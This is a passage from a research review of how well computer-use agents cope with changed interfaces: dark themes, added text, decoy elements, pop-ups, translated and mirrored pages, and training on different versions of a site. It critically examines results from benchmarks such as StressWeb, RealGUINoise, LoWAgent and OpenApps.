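| 480 × 320 | 48% | 47% |

The theme has the same colors at every resolution, so low contrast alone cannot explain a collapse only at the highest one. Remembered positions are also an unlikely cause, because a color theme does not move the buttons. The failure requires both a large screenshot and a dark page. The results do not show whether the model or the software that prepares its input is at fault.

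The versions with extra text are more relevant to layout, because added text can push controls down the page. UI-TARS removed a saved place from the map in 93% of runs in the default version and in every run with the black-and-white theme or the script font. It never succeeded with long or adversarial text, and it succeeded in 20% of runs with misleading text. An agent that clicked on remembered positions could produce this pattern, but UI-TARS had not trained on these apps. The text may have distracted the agent, or the agent may have had to scroll to find the right control. A record of where its clicks landed would help distinguish these explanations, but the team did not publish one.

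OpenApps therefore mainly provides evidence about themes, fonts and text. Its settings files can also change spacing and page width, but none of the eight versions was designed to rearrange the controls.

In a smaller test with GPT-4o, the input format mattered more than the theme. GPT-4o completed every task when it had the accessibility tree and 11% when it had only screenshots, in both the default and dark versions. A dark theme does not change the tree, so having the tree may partly explain why GPT-4o's and Claude's success varied little in the main test. But Kimi-VL and Qwen2.5-VL also had the tree, and their success varied much more.

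In another small test, UI-TARS added items to versions of the to-do list that used popular fonts and colors. It succeeded every time with all three color schemes and two of the three fonts, but only a third of the time with the third font, Roboto. The test had only three tasks, so the Roboto result could be due to chance.

### Loops, invalid actions and wrong apps

Ullrich and colleagues also counted loops, in which an agent repeats the same action or sequence of actions. In one example, GPT-4o clicked the same element dozens of times in a row. Failed runs averaged 1.5 loops and successful runs 0.2, so any version that causes more failures will tend to show more loops. UI-TARS averaged about 2.2 loops per run in the dark theme and about 1.2 in the default version.

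By contrast, its invalid actions fell from 2.1 per run in the default version to 0.7 in the dark theme. Invalid actions are those the harness cannot carry out, such as a badly written click or a command that does not exist. For UI-TARS, the most common ones include "finished()", which the harness did not accept. The count therefore partly reflects how often the model tried to end the task, so a lower count does not mean that the model interpreted the page better.

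Adding adversarial text raised the share of runs in which Qwen2.5-VL opened apps unrelated to the task from 3% in the default version to 45%. Yet its average success rate rose slightly with adversarial text and nearly tripled with misleading text. The largest gain was on a task that only requires opening a given page, where success rose from 6% to 100% with misleading text. The added text may have made the model click links more readily, which is enough to complete that task.

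### Rotated text, decoy elements and double-clicks

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and included changes of position. Its ten generated websites include a shop, an email service, a calendar and a ride-hailing service. Eight models attempted 149 tasks on the clean sites and again under six kinds of disturbance.

The visual disturbance resizes text, rotates elements and moves them. The DOM disturbance breaks up text in the page's code and adds redundant structure and hidden or decoy elements. The other four affect how the site responds. Some clicks and typed entries fail at random, pop-ups appear, or a control that normally takes one click takes two, with or without a notice on the page.

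The score is the share of checkpoints an agent passes, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form correctly. An agent can therefore earn credit on tasks it does not finish. The table gives averages over the eight models.

| Condition | Checkpoints passed | Fall from clean sites |
|---|---|---|
| Clean sites | 53.9% | |
| DOM disturbance | 49.9% | 4.0 points |
| Visual disturbance | 45.8% | 8.1 points |
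| 35% of actions fail | 46.2% | 7.7 points |
| Pop-ups | 43.0% | 10.9 points |
| Double-click needed, with a notice | 31.3% | 22.6 points |
| Double-click needed, no notice | 26.2% | 27.7 points |

Every model did worse under both the visual and the DOM disturbance. Computer science graduate students passed every checkpoint in all conditions. They averaged 7 steps with or without the visual disturbance, while the models averaged more than 60. The visual changes therefore did not make the sites much harder for people.

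Old coordinates are also unlikely to explain much of the 8-point fall. The prompt told agents to identify a button by its label or another property and to use coordinates only if that kept failing. A command to click the button labeled "Submit" works wherever the button is. Unfamiliar appearance is a likelier cause, since agents rarely see rotated text or misaligned buttons. Bai and colleagues do not separate rotation from movement, so the effect of movement alone is still untested.

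The double-click results are better evidence that agents follow a convention. On ordinary websites a single click opens or confirms something, and the agents kept single-clicking even when the page stated the double-click rule. In 96% of these runs, an agent performed exactly the same action at least twice in a row, compared with 58% on the clean sites. One agent repeated an action 92 times. People needed less than one extra step on average.

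The notice helped some models much more than others, raising Claude Opus 4.5's score from 28.9% to 39.0% but GLM-4.6V's only from 20.5% to 20.8%. This is reliance on learned behavior about how controls work rather than where they are. A model that keeps clicking in the usual way when a control works differently could still find a button that has moved.

### Pop-ups, delays and phone calls

In RealGUINoise, Wu and colleagues used copies of real sites, including Amazon, the BBC, Wikipedia and YouTube, for the web tasks. The models may well have known these layouts. The benchmark has 172 web tasks and 35 tasks in five open-source Android apps, with a limit of 10 steps. Five agent systems attempted the web tasks and two attempted the phone tasks.

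The 42 disturbances fall into four categories. The table shows how much each category lowered Pass@3, the pass@k measure with three attempts.

| Category | What it affects | Relative fall in Pass@3 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | Appearance, visibility and placement of elements | 16.0% |
| Behavioral | How the interface responds to an action | 23.1% |
| Logical | Meaning, through misleading or contradictory content | 26.7% |
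| Temporal | Delays and interruptions | 35.3% |

Results varied widely within these averages. Blurring the page in grayscale or washing out its colors had almost no effect, while incoming calls and notification banners on the phone could stop every task. The visual category mixes changes that move elements with changes that do not, so its 16% is a poor measure of the effect of position alone.

Pass@3 can also understate a loss of reliability. If an agent's chance of completing an easy task in one attempt falls from 90% to 60%, its Pass@3 falls only from 99.9% to 93.6%. On a hard task, Pass@3 can fall by more percentage points than the single-attempt rate. For example, a fall from 20% to 10% per attempt lowers Pass@3 from 49% to 27%. The same disturbance can therefore look milder for an agent that finds the tasks easy than for one that finds them hard.

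The strongest web agent, Self-Operating Computer, fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, and WebVoyager fell from 31.3% to 17.9%. Their losses were almost equal in percentage points (14.2 and 13.4), but the relative falls were 17% for Self-Operating Computer and 43% for WebVoyager.

On average, the phone agents lost more of their Pass@3 on obscure apps (36% and 79% for the two agents) than the web agents lost on well-known websites (14% to 43%). If memory of familiar layouts were the main cause, the losses should have been larger on the websites. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because the phone tasks had different agents and disturbances. There were also only 35 phone tasks, and the gap between the two phone agents is just six tasks.

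Under visual disturbances, agents that click at coordinates tended to lose less performance than several agents that choose an element from a list. If the coordinate-clicking agents relied on remembered coordinates, they should have lost more. But the systems also differ in how they plan, act and recover from errors, and Wu and colleagues treat the pattern as exploratory.

They also counted the steps someone would have to add, remove or replace to turn a clean run into a disturbed one, then divided by the length of the clean run to get the action difference rate. This rate averaged 0.81, or about eight edits for every ten steps, even when the agent succeeded in both runs. Visual disturbances had the highest rate of the four categories, 1.15, but lowered success the least, so agents can find another route after a visual change. As with flip rates, part of this difference would appear between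 two runs on an unchanged page.

### Interfaces made clearer for agents

All the disturbances so far were meant to make an interface harder or at least different. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents*, changed the interface to make it easier. They built a word processor with 63 functions. Its baseline design follows the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen's ten well-known rules of thumb for interfaces that people find easy to use. Revised designs keep the same functions and add one or more of four rules for agents:

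- make the state of the program and the labels of its buttons visible, without the need to hover over them
- keep the layout stable and the controls consistent
- provide an explicit control for each step forward or back
- supply documentation and ready-made procedures that an agent can follow

Three agents attempted tasks that depended on the redesigned parts. In the table, Agent-S3 uses GPT-5.4 mini to plan and a UI-TARS model to find where to click.

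| Agent | Baseline | All four rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13% | 59% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 12% | 54% |
| Agent-S3 | 21% | 61% |

The agents had not seen either design of the word processor before, so they could not have memorized where its controls were. The revised design also moved many controls, with larger labeled buttons and more use of sidebars, yet success rose by 40 to 46 points. A change of layout can evidently affect success a great deal by making the task easier or harder, so a fall of similar size on a redesigned site would not prove that an agent had relied on memory.

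Each rule also raised success when the team applied it alone. Agent-S3's success rate rose from 26% to 49% with visible states and labels. Grounding errors fell from 42% of its runs to 12% in a language model's classification of the failures, and human raters saw a similar decline. Reasoning failures rose from 25% of runs to 37%, probably because agents that could find the right button got far enough to make other mistakes. This redesign included larger buttons, so the improvement fits the evidence from single screenshots that models miss small targets.

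The rule about stable layouts raised success by 10 to 27 points, but this gain reflects easier actions as well as more consistent layouts. In one example, the baseline design requires the agent to drag an image to rotate or move it, while the revised design provides explicit controls. Agent-S3 had the largest gain, but its results varied widely between runs.

The size of these gains probably does not carry over to ordinary software. Liu and colleagues chose tasks that the redesign would affect, used one app, and gave agents ready-made procedures in the full version. Four researchers judged the designs about equally good for people, but they compared screenshots and standard sequences of steps without carrying out the tasks, so the baseline may also have been harder for people to use.

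### Which changes hurt most

In both *StressWeb* and RealGUINoise, changes in appearance do less harm than most changes in how an interface behaves. Visual changes also cause similar relative falls, 15% on StressWeb (the 8-point fall) and 16% on RealGUINoise. The match is partly a coincidence, because one benchmark counts checkpoints and the other counts tasks completed in three attempts.

The most harmful type of disturbance differed between the two benchmarks. On StressWeb, the changed click rule cut scores by about half, while random action failures cut them by only 14%. On RealGUINoise, delays and interruptions lowered scores the most. Step limits may explain some of the difference. An agent that has to wait for a page or dismiss a notification loses little if it has 100 steps, as on StressWeb, but can easily run out of steps if it has 10.

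The ranking also depends on how severe each disturbance is. Bai and colleagues made 35% of actions fail and chose a medium level of visual distortion. The ranking could change with a failure rate of 80% or a smaller rotation. Neither study put its disturbances on a common scale, for example by adjusting each one until it slowed people down by the same amount. The rankings therefore apply only to the particular settings tested.

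OpenApps fits the pattern for GPT-4o and Claude, which did well in every theme, but not for UI-TARS, which did worse in the dark theme than with any added text. Misleading text in OpenApps raised Qwen2.5-VL's success but lowered Kimi-VL's, so an average over agents could hide both effects.

### Whether stronger models are steadier

In OpenApps, the two strongest models' success rates varied least relative to how high they were. The tasks may partly explain this. On the default version, GPT-4o completed more than half of the tasks in every attempt and one task in none, so few tasks left its success rate much room both to rise and to fall. The models tested in OpenApps also all date from 2025 or earlier.

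RealGUINoise cannot show whether stronger models hold up better, because all but one of its agent systems used GPT-5.5. It does show that the software around the model, or harness, matters a lot. OpenManus and WebVoyager both ran on GPT-5.5, but their performance fell by 14% and 43% respectively, in relative terms. If each model had its own harness, differences this large could hide any advantage of a stronger model. Random variation is also a problem, as the mean shifts on DigiWorld showed.

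*StressWeb* makes the fairest comparison because it ran all eight models in the same harness with the same input. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than Claude Haiku 4.5 on the clean sites but lost more under the visual disturbance (13.4 and 11.8 points, compared with 4.5 for Haiku). The top two models on the clean sites, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost 6.6 and 5.6 points. Across all eight models, the correlation between the clean score and the loss is only about 0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

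## Changing the language of the interface

Translating a page changes almost every word on it but can leave the buttons nearly where they were. This is the reverse of tests that move controls and keep their labels, so it should separate agents that remember positions from agents that read. An agent that clicks remembered coordinates should still work when "Save" becomes "Speichern" in German, while an agent that reads the label will do worse if it reads German badly.

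Translation also changes some of the layout. "Speichern" has more than twice as many letters as "Save", so the button may widen and move the elements beside it. The label may also wrap onto a second line and push down everything below it. A different script needs different fonts, often with taller lines. Dates and numbers change format too. For example, a German shop writes 1,299.50 as 1.299,50.

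For languages written from right to left, such as Arabic and Urdu, designers usually mirror the whole page. On a page 1,280 pixels wide, this moves a button centered at (1000, 600) to (280, 600). If a stylesheet does the mirroring, the elements stay in the same order in the page's code and in any text list the agent receives.

| How the agent chooses | Page translated but not mirrored | Page mirrored but not translated |
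|---|---|---|
| Remembered coordinates | Works, unless longer labels have moved the target | Misses, unless the target is near the middle of the page |
| Remembered place in a text list | Works | Works, if the code keeps its order |
| Reading the labels | Does worse in a language it reads badly | Works about as well as before |

These predictions assume that the agent still understands the request. If researchers translate the request too, an agent with a perfect memory of the page can fail because it doesn't know which task to carry out.

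### Six websites in five languages

The largest of these language tests is LoWAgent, which Monjur and colleagues published in October 2026. Its six sites are a shop, a forum, a used-car market, a railway ticket office, a government portal and an airline. Each exists in English, Hindi, Bengali, Urdu and Amharic, a language of Ethiopia. The team chose the last four because language models have been trained on relatively little text in them. They translated both the requests and the pages, and native speakers reviewed the translations.

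The table shows success rates on 450 tasks in English, then the change in percentage points for each other language. The last five models are open, so anyone can download and run them.

| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4% | −1.5 | −3.7 | −4.0 | −7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.3% | −6.6 | −7.3 | −9.3 | −16.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.6% | −8.9 | −11.2 | −15.6 | −14.7 |
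| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.2% | −10.4 | −14.4 | −15.1 | −33.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.9% | −12.2 | −9.8 | −11.1 | −18.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45.1% | −8.7 | −13.1 | −11.8 | −15.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.9% | −11.6 | −16.0 | −12.7 | −34.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.7% | 0.0 | −1.8 | −4.7 | −6.7 |

Gemini completed only seven fewer tasks in Hindi, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the open models lost more than the three commercial ones, and Llama 3.1 8B completed just 6.4% of the tasks in Amharic. Gemma 3 4B lost little because its score was low to begin with. All the models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the losses might be smaller in ordinary use.

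The look of the page cannot explain any of these losses, because the agent's browser never draws it. The browser fetches the page's code and gives the model a numbered list of links and a numbered list of forms, so the agent never sees a wider button, a taller font or a mirrored page. Monjur and colleagues state that Urdu appears in a right-to-left script but not whether they mirrored the Urdu pages, though mirroring would make no difference for these 450 tasks.

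An agent could still have relied on an element's place in the list. All five versions of a site run on the same code, so a given link probably has the same number in each. A model that chose by number would have kept its score in every language, as long as it understood the request. The lower scores suggest that the models depend on the words. They are not evidence about remembered layouts, because the sites were new.

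### Which part of the loss is reading

The losses of OpenAI's models differ noticeably across the six sites. If the models simply read Bengali or Urdu less well than English, their losses should be roughly similar on all six. The losses in the table are averages over the four languages.

| Model | Loss on the shop | Average loss on the other five sites |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 4 points | 4 points |
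| GPT-5.6 Luna | 27 points | 7 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 points | 8 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 40 points | 14 points |

Gemini's small loss shows that the shop's tasks remained solvable after translation. Prices may explain some of the larger losses, since the shop converts them into local currency and usually displays them in local numerals. In one example from the paper, an agent working in Bengali finds the right kind of product but skips the price filter and chooses an item outside the price limit. But unfamiliar numerals cannot be the whole cause, because GPT-6 Luna lost 43 points on the Amharic shop, which keeps Western numerals. It also lost 28 points on the Urdu airline site, which keeps both Western numerals and US dollars.

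Hindi and Urdu make a useful comparison because they share most of their grammar and everyday vocabulary but use different scripts. Seven of the eight models did worse in Urdu than in Hindi, and the average gap across all eight was about 3 points. The agents never saw the page, so the gap must come from the text. A similar gap in a screenshot test would therefore be weak evidence that agents rely on layout, even though researchers might blame it on the mirrored Urdu page.

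LoWAgent includes 150 tasks with screenshots, on the shop, the forum and the car market. Each starts from a reference picture, and the agent has to find the matching item. Every model did worse on these than on the text tasks. The best one succeeded on about 60% in English, and success was again lower in the other languages. But the agent also receives the text list, and every link and form has the same number in the list and the screenshot. The agent never has to give coordinates, so even these tasks are a weak test of whether it relies on remembered screen positions.

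The gap between languages also depends on what else is on the page. In another condition, a cookie notice and an advertisement for an app block entry to each site. The advertisement always lists "Install the app" before "No thanks", and choosing the first option fails the task. Gemini's success rate fell from 86.4% to about 11% in English and to between 13% and 21% in the other languages. GPT-6 Luna completed 64% of the tasks in English and 58% to 69% in the others, so most of its language gap disappeared. Weaker reading of the other languages cannot explain why Gemini did worst in English. A habit of choosing the first link could lower success in every language, but success rates alone do not show which link the agents chose or whether they got past the cookie notice.

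### Training in all five languages at once

Monjur and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on the sites. They used 15 text tasks per site in all five languages and kept the other 60 for testing. At each step the model proposed eight actions, and training rewarded those with the same effect as the reference solution. Success rose by about 5% overall, and the gains were larger in the other four languages than in English. The team takes this as a sign that the models learned to understand the languages better and did not just become familiar with the sites.

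The larger gains fit that reading, but they could also have occurred because the models started from lower scores in the other languages and so had more room to improve. Learning that a certain link number opens the order page would also help in every language, because the lists probably keep the same order.

Training on the English sites alone would give a clearer answer. If the model then improved almost as much in Bengali, better Bengali would be an unlikely cause. The model might have learned link numbers or a sensible procedure for shopping. Shuffling the links on the Bengali site would help distinguish the two, because remembered numbers would then lead to the wrong pages.

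### German apps with the request unchanged

Unlike LoWAgent, OpenApps keeps the wording of the request fixed when its six apps switch to German. An agent might therefore have to work out that "add to my to-do list" refers to a page with a German title. All the agents in the table except UI-TARS-1.5 received the accessibility tree as well as screenshots.

| Agent | Default | German |
|---|---|---|
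| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 79% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 41% | 42% |
| Kimi-VL | 21% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 2% |

About half of Claude's gain in German comes from one of the 15 tasks, forwarding a message. Its success rate on that task rose from 22% to 75% over a small number of runs, so the overall gain doesn't show that German helped it.

Kimi-VL's drop in success from 93% to zero on the task that only requires opening a given page is too large to dismiss in the same way. It also opened apps unrelated to the task in 50% of runs, up from 25%. If Kimi-VL had found the page by its usual place on the screen, translating the interface should have lowered its success less. It may have been matching English words in the request to English words on the page. However, adversarial text in English cut its success on the same task to 13%, so unfamiliar text of any kind may disrupt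 its performance.

UI-TARS kept its score, which is the predicted result in the table for an agent that relies on positions. But these apps were new to it, so it may instead have read the German, recognized icons, or guessed from where such controls usually are.

In smaller tests, Ullrich and colleagues translated the to-do list into German, French and Spanish. UI-TARS and GPT-4o with the accessibility tree succeeded every time in every language, and GPT-4o with screenshots alone always failed, so the results don't show which language is harder. In a separate test of 12 tasks, UI-TARS completed 67% in English, 75% in German and 67% with both languages mixed in the same apps. These differences are too small to interpret.

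The German and LoWAgent results are consistent with each other if the models' ability to read the language explains most of the loss. Language models are trained on far more German than Amharic, and the stronger models in OpenApps did no worse in German. The phone tests by Lee and colleagues also fit this explanation, since changing the language lowered GPT-4o's success less than moving the icons did.

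### Automatic translation in the browser

Browsers can also translate a site's text into the user's language. RealGUINoise imitates this with a disturbance called "Language Swap". Browser translation mostly replaces text in place, so it should move page elements less than switching to a separately designed foreign-language version would.

Wu and colleagues class the language swap as a visual disturbance, along with cookie banners, small fonts, embedded advertisements and blurring. The 16% fall is an average across the category, so it doesn't show the effect of translation alone. A swap could do more harm than a small font if the agent cannot read the new language, or almost none if it can. Translation also fits awkwardly in this category because it can affect what an agent understands even when it finds every button. By contrast, the benchmark places regional dialect among its logical disturbances,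 which affect meaning.

### Mirroring a page without translating it

To separate an agent's ability to read the interface from its reliance on layout, researchers need four versions of the same site, in English and Urdu, each with and without a mirrored layout. The request given to the agent should stay in English in all four. Neither LoWAgent nor OpenApps includes this comparison.

Suppose two agents have trained on the ordinary English version, and each completes 80% of its tasks there. These invented results show why the two middle versions matter:

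| Version of the site | Agent that reads labels | Agent that remembers positions |
|---|---|---|
| English, not mirrored | 80% | 80% |
| English, mirrored | 78% | 52% |
| Urdu, not mirrored | 52% | 78% |
| Urdu, mirrored | 50% | 50% |

If a test compared only ordinary English with mirrored Urdu, both agents' scores would fall by 30 points. Testing the agents on mirrored English as well shows that the second depends on the page layout, and testing them on unmirrored Urdu shows that the first depends on the language.

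The mirrored English version is easy to produce. Web browsers can lay out a page from right to left in any language, and Android's developer settings have an option to force a right-to-left layout on the whole phone. Testers would still have to check that nothing overlaps or disappears, because a site that wasn't designed to be mirrored may break.

The useful targets are narrow ones near the left or right edge. A button in the middle of the page doesn't move, and neither does a list row that fills the width of a phone screen.

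If an agent performs worse on a mirrored English interface, that still would not prove it remembered the site. Li and colleagues found that UI-TARS-1.5 and GTA1 click less accurately toward the right side of the screen, so moving a menu from left to right could hurt them on any site. But mirroring makes the old positions easy to calculate. On a page of width W, a target now centered at x used to be at W − x, so researchers can compare how often wrong clicks land there with how often they do so on an unfamiliar mirrored site.

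The Urdu versions can also help distinguish memorized layouts from learned conventions. Urdu readers are used to mirrored pages, so an agent that has learned the conventions of Urdu websites should look for the menu on the right in Urdu and on the left in English. An agent that has memorized the English site it trained on would look on the left in both languages.

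## Training on one version of a site and testing on others

Outsiders do not know which sites a commercial model was trained on, but researchers can train a model themselves on one version of a site and compare its success on every version before and after training.

Ishmam and Marino ran the most complete experiment of this kind on their three sites: an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop. Versions 1 to 5 of each site imitate designs from successive periods, such as Wikipedia in 2001 and in 2023. Version 6 is a plain design that belongs to no period. Each of the 231 goals has the same correct answer on every version.

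People completed 97.1% of the goals on every version, so none of the designs makes the goals impossible. The identical rates are weak evidence that the versions are equally difficult, because participants first attempted each goal on one randomly chosen version, then repeated only the goals they had failed and some harder ones on all six. The easier goals were counted as solved on every version after being solved on one, and people who repeated a goal could have remembered the answer.

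### Success before and after training

The team trained three small open models by behavior cloning on successful GPT-5 runs. It trained them on 128 of the goals and tested them on the other 103, so a model could not score well by repeating a route memorized for a particular goal. All three worked from the accessibility tree. The table gives success rates for one of them, Qwen-3 4B.

| Training | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Version 6 |
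|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Version 1 | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
| Version 5 | 13.6% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training on version 1 cut the success rate by about half on version 5 and from 23.0% to 12.9% on version 6. It also widened the gap in success rate between versions 1 and 5 from 3.2 to 13.3 percentage points.

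The agent's success rate on version 1 rose by only one point. With 103 goals and three runs of each, these success rates have standard errors of roughly 2 to 4 points, so that rise is well within chance. The drops of 9 and 10 points are much harder to attribute to chance, especially since the trained and untrained models attempted the same goals.

After training on all five historical versions, the model completed 29.7% of the goals on version 6, which it had never seen, up 6.7 percentage points from before training. The average gain on the five training versions was 11.4 points, so more than half of the gain carried over to the new design.

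### Results that fit less neatly

Ishmam and Marino conclude that success drops more the further the test version is from the training version. When trained on version 1, Qwen-3 4B fits this pattern, and its success rate falls with each version through version 5. Llama 3.1 8B breaks the pattern after the same training, completing 12.0% of the goals on version 3 but 17.8% on version 4, almost as many as on version 1 (18.1%).

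After training on version 5, Llama completed 14.6% of the goals on that version and slightly more on versions 2, 3, 4 and 6. It may still have learned something specific to version 5, since that version's pop-up advertisements and more complex pages may make the goals harder to complete.

The experiment includes a way to correct for that, because the team trained one copy of each model on version 1 and another on version 5. Let S(i, j) be the success rate on version j after training on version i. The average advantage of having trained on the version used in the test is:

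H = ½ [S(1, 1) − S(5, 1) + S(5, 5) − S(1, 5)]

Each subtraction compares two copies on the same version, so the version's difficulty cancels out. If one copy is better in general, that cancels out too.

| Model | Advantage on version 1 | Advantage on version 5 | Average (H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 9.4 points | 10.4 points | 9.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5 points | 7.5 points | 6.0 points |
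| Qwen-3 4B Thinking | −0.3 points | 8.7 points | 4.2 points |

All three averages are positive, so the models learned something that worked better on the version of the site they were trained on. Each average has a standard error of at least 2 points, so the evidence is strong for Qwen-3 4B and weak for the Thinking model, a variant that writes out long reasoning before it acts.

Training on version 1 also halved the Thinking model's success on version 1 itself, from 29.1% to 14.6%, which a redesign cannot explain. The authors suggest that imitating GPT-5's reasoning style interfered with the model's own. Some of its losses on the other versions probably have the same cause.

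Plain behavior cloning, which teaches only the teacher's actions, gave another result that does not fit the pattern expected from memorizing layouts. After Qwen-3 4B was trained this way on version 6, it completed 18.1% of the goals on that version, down from 23.0% before training, but it completed 23.0% on version 4. The training hurt its performance more on version 6 than on most of the versions it had not trained on.

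### What the single-version agents had learned

None of the trained agents saw a screenshot, so remembered coordinates and colors cannot explain these losses. The remaining possible explanations are remembered element numbers, positions in the text list, button wording and the order of steps.

The versions differ in all of these ways. On the shop's pages, the average number of elements an agent can click or type in ranges from 4 to 35, and the average length of the accessibility tree varies fourfold. Several changes also alter the steps themselves:

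- In version 5 of the news site, an agent has to click a search icon before the search box is available.
- The shop puts product details on separate pages in versions 1 to 3 and in tabs on one page in versions 4 and 5.
- Later versions of the encyclopedia suggest articles as the agent types, while the oldest accepts only an exact title.

The search icon may have caused one of the largest drops in success. The three models trained with plain cloning on version 6 averaged about 5% success on version 5 of the news site, compared with more than 20% on its other versions. An agent that had learned to fill in the search box immediately would fail on version 5 even if it could find the box anywhere on the page. Ishmam and Marino saw agents make errors at this icon but did not count how many failures it caused.

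The encyclopedia could help separate the effect of layout from the effects of content and length, because its pages change much less in structure. The accessibility tree of its longest version is only 1.1 times as long as that of its shortest. If the performance of agents trained on version 1 fell as much on the encyclopedia as on the shop, extra clutter would be an unlikely cause. But the published results for these agents combine all three sites. A record of the element numbers the agents chose would be more direct evidence of whether they rely on memorized layouts.

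The losses therefore show dependence on the training version as a whole. Some of this dependence may be on layout, meaning remembered list positions, but the experiment does not measure how much.

### The same model with text and with labeled screenshots

Before any training on these sites, the team also tested models that can read images. Qwen-3 VL 8B received either the accessibility tree or a labeled screenshot (set-of-marks).

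| Input | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | 20.7% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 27.5% | 19.4% | 23.9% |
| Set-of-marks | 2.6% | 4.5% | 7.8% | 21.4% | 14.2% | 21.0% |

When the input was text, success rates varied by 8 points across designs, only slightly more than chance could produce. With labeled screenshots, they varied by 19 points, and the three oldest designs had the lowest rates. The goals and the model were the same, so the difference comes from the form of the input.

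The model had not trained on these copies. It may have learned conventions from modern websites, including the real sites that the later versions imitate, and so looked in the wrong places on the older versions. Ishmam and Marino saw several image-reading models fail to find the search box at the bottom of the oldest encyclopedia and click on parts of the page that do nothing. But the models may also have missed the box because it is at the bottom of a long article, outside the window until the agent scrolls, whereas a text list can include it from the start.

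Other models showed a smaller contrast. Gemma 3 12B's success rate varied by 7.4 points with labeled screenshots and 6.5 with the accessibility tree. Plain screenshots don't help settle the question, because Qwen-3 VL 8B completed less than 1% of the goals with them.

### One plan for every version

Since recorded clicks often fail after a redesign, Ishmam and Marino collected written plans instead. In the plan for checking whether the encyclopedia's articles on biology and physics mention biophysics, the agent searches for "Biology", checks the related pages, and then does the same for "Physics". These steps don't depend on where the search box is.

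Language models draft each plan from the goal and its correct answer. A person then tries the plan on one version of the site and adds checkpoints that don't refer to anything specific to that version. GPT-5 follows the finished plan on all six versions, and the team keeps the runs that reach the right answer. Of 768 attempts, 757 succeeded. In a small trial without the human corrections, GPT-5 succeeded in only 60% to 70% of attempts.

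When the team repeated the human work for 20 goals, correcting a plan took an average of 27 seconds, while demonstrating the goal by hand took 1 minute 57 seconds. People would also have to repeat the demonstration for every version of the site.

At each step GPT-5 writes its reasoning, a plan, notes to remember, and finally an action. Plain cloning trains the smaller model on the action alone, while the team's method trains it on the whole response:

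plain loss = −E[log π(a | h)]

full loss = −E[log π(y | h)], where y = (reasoning, plan, memory, action)

Here h is the current page and the agent's own earlier responses, π is the probability that the model gives to the teacher's output, and E is the average over the recorded steps. During testing, the smaller model has to write its own plan instead of receiving the human-corrected one.

The next table shows why the extra text matters. It gives success rates averaged over all six versions.

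| Training | Qwen-3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4% | 0.7% |
| Actions only, version 6 | 19.5% | 3.3% |
| Actions only, all six versions | 18.5% | 0.3% |
| Actions and reasoning, all six versions | 27.4% | 23.6% |
| Full responses, all six versions | 37.7% | 27.0% |

Showing the models all six versions did not help when they learned only the actions. Varied pages were evidently not enough on their own.

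A separate comparison on version 6 varied which parts of the response the model was trained on. Qwen-3 4B completed 23.3% of the goals after training on actions alone. Adding memory alone raised this to 25.2%, reasoning alone to 25.9% and plans alone to 29.5%. Adding all three raised it to 38.5%. The gain was largest on goals that involve more than one site (from 21.7% to 49.3%) and small on the news site (from 42.4% to 47.0%). Since the agent sees only the latest page, it needs notes to carry an answer from one site to another. Much of the benefit may therefore come from better memory during a task and have little to do with redesigns.

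These figures are less precise than they look. Actions-only training on all six versions scores 16.5% on version 6 in the main results but 23.3% in the separate comparison, which appears to use the same setup. Either the setups differed in a way the paper does not describe, or results vary by several percentage points between training runs.

The authors also report that full training made outcomes more consistent. The share of goals with mixed outcomes (success on at least one version and failure on at least one other) fell from 75.3% to 63.8%. They attribute mixed outcomes to differences between the versions, but chance also produces them. An agent with a 20% chance of success at every goal on every version would have mixed outcomes on 74% of goals (1 − 0.2⁶ − 0.8⁶).

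### Five versions also meant more data

The comparison between training on one version and on five is flawed because the amount of training data also differs. The 757 successful runs come to about 126 per version, so the five-version models trained on roughly 630 runs and the single-version models on about 126. The paper does not mention any attempt to equalize these amounts.

More training data should help a model on every version of a site, including the one the single-version model was trained on, whereas learning to handle redesigns should help mainly on unfamiliar versions. To compare these two effects, the table shows how far each model trained on five versions leads the same model trained on one.

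| Model and version of the single-version copy | Lead on that version | Lead on unseen version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B, version 1 | 8.7 points | 16.8 points |
| Qwen-3 4B, version 5 | 10.9 points | 11.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, version 1 | 11.0 points | 14.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, version 5 | 9.7 points | 9.7 points |
| Qwen-3 4B Thinking, version 1 | 18.4 points | 14.6 points |
| Qwen-3 4B Thinking, version 5 | 14.3 points | 12.0 points |

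On average, the five-version models led by about 12 points on the familiar version and 13 on the unseen one, so most of their advantage did not depend on the design being unfamiliar. Their lead was clearly larger on version 6 only in the comparison with Qwen-3 4B trained on version 1, where the difference was about 8 points.

Ishmam and Marino offer a mathematical argument that variety should matter separately from quantity. Suppose the versions a model meets are random draws from all possible designs, and it trains on k of them with M examples from each. With probability at least 1 − δ, its average loss on a new version is at most its training loss plus two terms:

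B√[ln(4|Θ|/δ) / 2kM] + B√[ln(4|Θ|/δ) / 2k]

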